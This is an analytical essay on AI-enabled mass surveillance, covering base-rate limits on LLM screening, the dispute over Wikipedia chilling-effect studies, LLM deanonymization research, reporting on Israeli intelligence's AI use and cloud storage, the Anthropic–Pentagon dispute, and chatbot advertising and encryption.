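Terrorists are as rare in a search of conversations as in a search of phone records, so most people flagged would again be innocent. Schneier had made this objection to data mining. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, he noted that false positives are merely annoying in advertising but do more harm when algorithms decide people's credit ratings, their treatment at airports or the targets of drones.

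Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100 million are plotting attacks, and an LLM that reads everyone's conversations finds 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be plotters.

The government could run a second automated check on everyone flagged. If this check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 980 plotters and 100 innocent people would remain, and precision would rise to about 91%. But two LLMs given the same transcript will probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a novelist describing the plot of a thriller. If the second check repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 10,000 innocent people would remain and precision would be only 9%. Checking travel or purchase records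 would probably help more than analyzing the same transcript again.

Officers could also do the second check themselves. At an hour per person, it would take about 50 officers a year, which a large police force could manage. So the base rate doesn't make the search useless, but officers would be reading the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people to find 990 plotters. The number of innocent people could be much higher, since the false alarm rate of 0.1% is only an assumption. As *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* points out, there are few known terrorists to learn from, and a system that does well on its training data may do much worse on a real population. An LLM can work from a description, so it needs fewer examples, but its developers would still need real cases to measure its errors.

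Mass spying would work far better against protesters than against terrorists, although Schneier listed plotting a crime and planning to attend a protest in the same sentence. If a million of the 100 million people plan to attend a protest, a system with the same error rates would find 990,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,000 others. About 91% of its flags would be right after a single pass.

A government that mainly wants to intimidate people can tolerate even more mistakes. If the police question someone over a private remark, that person's friends will probably be more careful about what they say, even if the police misunderstood the remark. Mistakes may make the intimidation more effective, because people can't be sure that behaving well will keep them out of trouble.

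### Whether people censor themselves

Schneier claimed in the Slate essay that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, and that spying would make this worse. He developed the claim in July 2026 in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay with Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar who studies chilling effects. They wrote that AI was already doing work that used to require human analysts.

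The two authors argued that governments often want the self-censorship. They quoted Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the technology company Oracle, as saying that citizens will "be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting". They also described a Chinese man, Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major junction, and an electronic billboard displayed his name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. This is a good example of intimidation but not of spying in Schneier's sense, because nobody needed to know what Lao Duan had said.

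Much of the evidence for self-censorship comes from Penney's own research. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people avoided Wikipedia articles on terrorism after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. He chose 48 articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before the disclosures and another to those after, and tested whether the level and the slope had changed.

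Views immediately dropped by over 30% of the May total. Wars in Gaza had caused two huge spikes in readers of the article on Hamas, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. Total views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and now fell by about 26,000 a month. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% in June 2013, but Penney argued that this still left a drop of about 10% for the terrorism articles. When the study came out, Schneier (2016) welcomed it in *Documenting the Chilling Effects of NSA Surveillance* as evidence for the self-censorship he had described in *Data and Goliath*.

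The results then became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. The US Department of Justice paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two had it in May. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an article can have its busiest month during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013.

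His point about the total is stronger. Views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombings, and were already falling in May, before Snowden became known. A line fitted to the earlier months slopes up towards that peak, which makes the drop in June look larger than it was. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, added that Penney had not corrected for the dip in Wikipedia's traffic every summer, when students are away from school.

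Penney (2019) answered in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that combining the articles removes random noise, and that a break in June fitted the data better than one in March, April or May. He also showed that views of the four articles people considered most sensitive, including "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", rose until June and then fell. But people might well look up these articles after a bombing. For "ammonium nitrate", Penney had replaced the 138,363 views in April with 49,316, the average of March and May, which removed the spike that Salzberg thought the bombings might have caused.

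The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but noted that he counted only views from desktop computers. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic rose from 12% to 32% during the 32-month study, which alone would cut desktop views by 23% even if just as many people were reading. This could explain much of the gradual decline after June 2013, but not a sudden drop in one month. Salzberg also followed the articles to 2018 and, after a rough correction for mobile readers, found no lasting fall.

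Some people probably avoided these articles for a while, but the drop was likely well below 25%. Other studies that Penney cites also point to a small effect. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after June 2013, and Sören Preibusch found that changes in people's privacy behaviour after the disclosures "faded quickly".

All of these studies measured people's reactions to news about the NSA, so they can't show whether people would hold back more if they knew that software understood their conversations. Schneier did not distinguish the two cases in the 2024 interview, saying that surveillance and spying were "both the same here". People would probably speak more guardedly if they thought software was following every word, but his prediction that spying will make self-censorship worse remains untested.

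Schneier and Penney's largest claim is about social change. They argued that same-sex relationships and marijuana, once illegal and widely considered immoral, became accepted and then legal only because some people first broke the rules in private. If AI surveillance stops people from experimenting like this, they wrote, "social progress becomes impossible". "Impossible" is too strong, because the counterculture grew in the 1950s and 1960s despite the FBI's wiretaps, informants and opened mail, which the essay itself mentions. Schneier and Penney consider those methods archaic next to modern AI, and an agency with paper index cards could not have monitored everyone's private life. But people also broke those rules when they knew that the police might arrest them, so the effect of AI surveillance would depend on how harshly a government punished the violations it found.

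## AI analysis of people's words and records, 2024 to 2026

Schneier's Slate essay was a forecast and gave no example of a government using an LLM to read a whole population's conversations. Researchers have since measured how well LLMs can identify people from what they write. Journalists have reported that an army stores the phone calls of millions of people and uses AI to search intercepted conversations.

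### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who post under a pseudonym have long relied on the hours of work it takes to unmask them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI removes that protection. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts. An LLM summarised each user's posts, and the researchers stripped out names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

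The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

In a separate test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their system shortlisted the 100 accounts that most resembled each profile, and LLMs then picked one or none. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%, or one person. The shortlisting step alone found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from using LLMs to choose among the candidates.

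These people were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. They had publicly tied their accounts to their names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they posted, and the researchers left in details such as institutions and interests. Someone hiding from an employer would probably not mention the employer. Lermen and colleagues accept that they may therefore have overestimated recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for truly pseudonymous accounts, because a well-calibrated system doesn't guess when it has too little information.

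Even so, precision could be much lower in practice. Everyone in the matching test had an account in the pool, and the system made only four or five wrong matches. If it made mistakes at the same rate but only one person in a hundred had an account there, it would produce about as many wrong matches as right ones.

The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, 33 of whom had discussed their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be right, though they had to check by hand and could not be certain. Scientists may be unusually easy to identify because they publish papers about the work they describe.

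People who write more are also easier to match across profiles. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each person's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues think LLMs threaten anonymity mainly by lowering the cost of an investigation, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Schneier had made the same argument about eavesdropping. The LLM agents read public posts, so this isn't spying in Schneier's sense, but they can automatically link nameless records to real people, which de Montjoye and colleagues had no way to do with their location data. The method needs people's writing and has not been shown to work on locations alone.

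### The phone calls of millions of Palestinians

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's eavesdropping unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Several sources said the aim of the new project was to store "a million calls an hour".

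The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. If all the data were phone calls, 100,000 people working full time would need about a year to listen to them.

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models to transcribe conversations, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew, and sort and search them. Two sources said the army used these models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model used to detect words suggesting "troublemaking".

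The LLM was a separate project, and the evidence that the army has used it is much weaker. The army was training it on about 100 billion words of Arabic. Some of these came from intercepted conversations, because little is written in the spoken dialects. Sources said the LLM was meant to answer questions about specific people. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not tell whether the army had deployed it.

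Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Its co-founder, Ori Goshen, said an officer could use an LLM to find out whether two people had ever met, a question close to those Schneier had imagined. Goshen also warned that LLMs often give answers that make no sense.

The smaller models were less capable than the system Schneier described, but they had already saved people a lot of work. Commanders in the West Bank could read translated conversations without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources said arrests had become significantly more frequent as a result.

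Yossi Sariel, who ran Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, became interested in mass surveillance after a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, and Sariel wrote that some people did not know even a day earlier that they would attack. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Attackers like these are a strong argument for watching people who are not suspects, but their phone calls cannot reveal a plan before they have decided to attack. The army would have to look for signs of anger, and many angry people never attack anyone.

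Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives. One officer said it was reassuring that the system would detect someone who said they wanted to become a martyr. Another, who had served in the West Bank, told +972 Magazine that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". False alarms matter little for that purpose, because an officer who already knows whom to arrest needs only something incriminating.

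The army told +972 Magazine that professionals led a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible. In response to the August investigation, it said that it followed international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it and had never done so.

### What Microsoft could check

Microsoft contradicted part of that denial seven weeks later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, company president Smith said that Microsoft had found evidence supporting elements of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions, citing its ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

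Microsoft examined only its own business records because it had promised not to open customers' files in this type of investigation. It could tell that the ministry was storing data, but not whether the files were recorded calls. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting, which drew on sources who knew things Microsoft could not check. A cloud company that keeps its customers' data confidential may have to rely on leaks to enforce a ban on mass surveillance.

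Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026, as Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (2026). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised better checks on national security contracts. It continues to sell cloud and AI services, including translation, to the ministry. The summary also mentions reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor.

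In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* described a further *Guardian* investigation. According to leaked documents and military sources, Israel had sent Amazon large amounts of intelligence material, including 3.5 million photographs for facial recognition in early 2024. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what its customers did in its cloud, and the army declined to comment. The army evidently had another supplier well before Microsoft cut off the services, though the photographs were separate from the call archive.

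### Purchased data and the Pentagon

A government can also obtain records without intercepting anything, by buying commercially available data. This term covers records about people, such as phone locations and browsing histories, that anyone can buy from data brokers. Schneier and Cohn noted in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress the bureau buys information on Americans and intends to continue. The Supreme Court's rulings on location data did not concern purchases like these.

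These purchases became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its LLM, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

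Anthropic objected that the government could lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal.

Existing law makes some uses unlikely, since the Constitution and the Pentagon's own intelligence rules restrict what the military can do with information about Americans. But the two sides could agree that mass surveillance is illegal and still disagree about whether analysing purchased records counts as mass surveillance. It plainly does under Schneier's definition, but an official who thinks, as Baker did, that collecting data is different from looking at it might say it doesn't count, at least until somebody searches for a particular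 person.

The Pentagon also had a reason to reject Anthropic's terms that was unrelated to spying on Americans. Emil Michael, an under secretary, doubted whether the military could rely on a supplier that might disable its software. In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic's technology a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two laws.

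On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Guariglia described the ruling in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) and noted that the judge left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The ruling did not decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data.

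A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect that day. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would likely grant one.

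Judge Henderson warned in dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Microsoft could enforce its ban against a foreign ministry and lose some business, but an American AI company that tries to enforce a similar ban against the Pentagon may lose far more while the September ruling stands.

### What people tell chatbots

Schneier predicted in 2023 that advertisers would want what people say, and that once one company collected it, others would follow. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it showed them. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. The company said it would match advertisements to the subject of a conversation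 but would not give or sell conversations to advertisers.

This is roughly what Schneier expected, although Meta also said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements. That excludes many of the secrets Schneier thought advertisers would demand. However, a company can exclude these conversations only if its software first identifies what they are about.

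Companies also monitor chatbot users for security reasons. In 2024, Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, and many security experts concluded that it must be watching its users. Barath Raghavan and Schneier discussed the case in an essay listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "Privacy and Surveillance"*. Under Schneier's definition, this monitoring is spying if the company learns what users wrote, however good its reasons. Some people objected to the term, since everyone expects a cloud company to monitor its service.

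### What encryption still hides

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation hold the keys, so the company in between passes on scrambled data that it cannot read. Apple offers a similar protection for most of the data people keep in iCloud. Schneier wrote in a February 2025 essay on the same Schneier on Security page that mathematics, not policy, stops Apple from reading this data. Apple cannot read the files because it has no key, whereas Meta can change its advertising rules whenever it likes.

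A government can still stop people from using the protection. In January 2025, the UK demanded that Apple weaken iCloud's security for users worldwide, and Apple took steps the next month to comply for UK users.

Encryption usually leaves metadata visible, and it cannot hide a question from a chatbot company, because the company is at one end of the conversation. To summarise an encrypted message, an AI assistant on a phone has to read the text after the phone has decrypted it. The text can stay on the phone if the model runs there. If the phone sends it to a server, the company running the server may be able to read it, and so may a government that orders the company to hand over a copy. One person's assistant can expose what everyone else in a group chat wrote, even if nobody else in the chat uses an assistant.

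AI has made mass spying easier, but encryption partly offsets this because an agency can break into one suspect's phone much more easily than into everybody's.

### What investigators gain and what Schneier proposes

AI analysis can help investigators without mass surveillance. A detective trying to identify who wrote anonymous threats could spend a few dollars on an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, and would not need a database of everybody's private messages. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told +972 Magazine that an analyst using an LLM might notice threats that people would miss. She warned that the LLM might also draw false connections, with very serious consequences.

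Schneier and Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who led the EFF for many years, argued in September 2026 that the US national security agencies had never published a full analysis of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance. They made a similar complaint about the police. They say Flock, which sells networks of cameras that read number plates, treats a match in its database as a solved crime. A match may help to find a stolen car, but it may also lead nowhere, and the police might have found the car anyway.

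Schneier and Cohn want the US to reconsider its move after 2001 from targeted to mass surveillance. They repeat the point from *Data and Goliath* that governments get most of their data from private companies, which is a good reason to limit collection by companies as well as searches by governments.

In January 2024, Schneier and Raghavan proposed decoupling, in which different companies each see only part of a person's data, so that no single company can put together the whole picture. LLMs may make this less effective, since Lermen and colleagues used them to link separate accounts from their contents alone. Decoupling would work better if the companies also kept less of what people wrote.

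In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a narrower remedy, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. For much of the data that brokers sell, the bill would have closed the gap that Anthropic complained about, but private companies could still have bought the same records and analysed them with AI.
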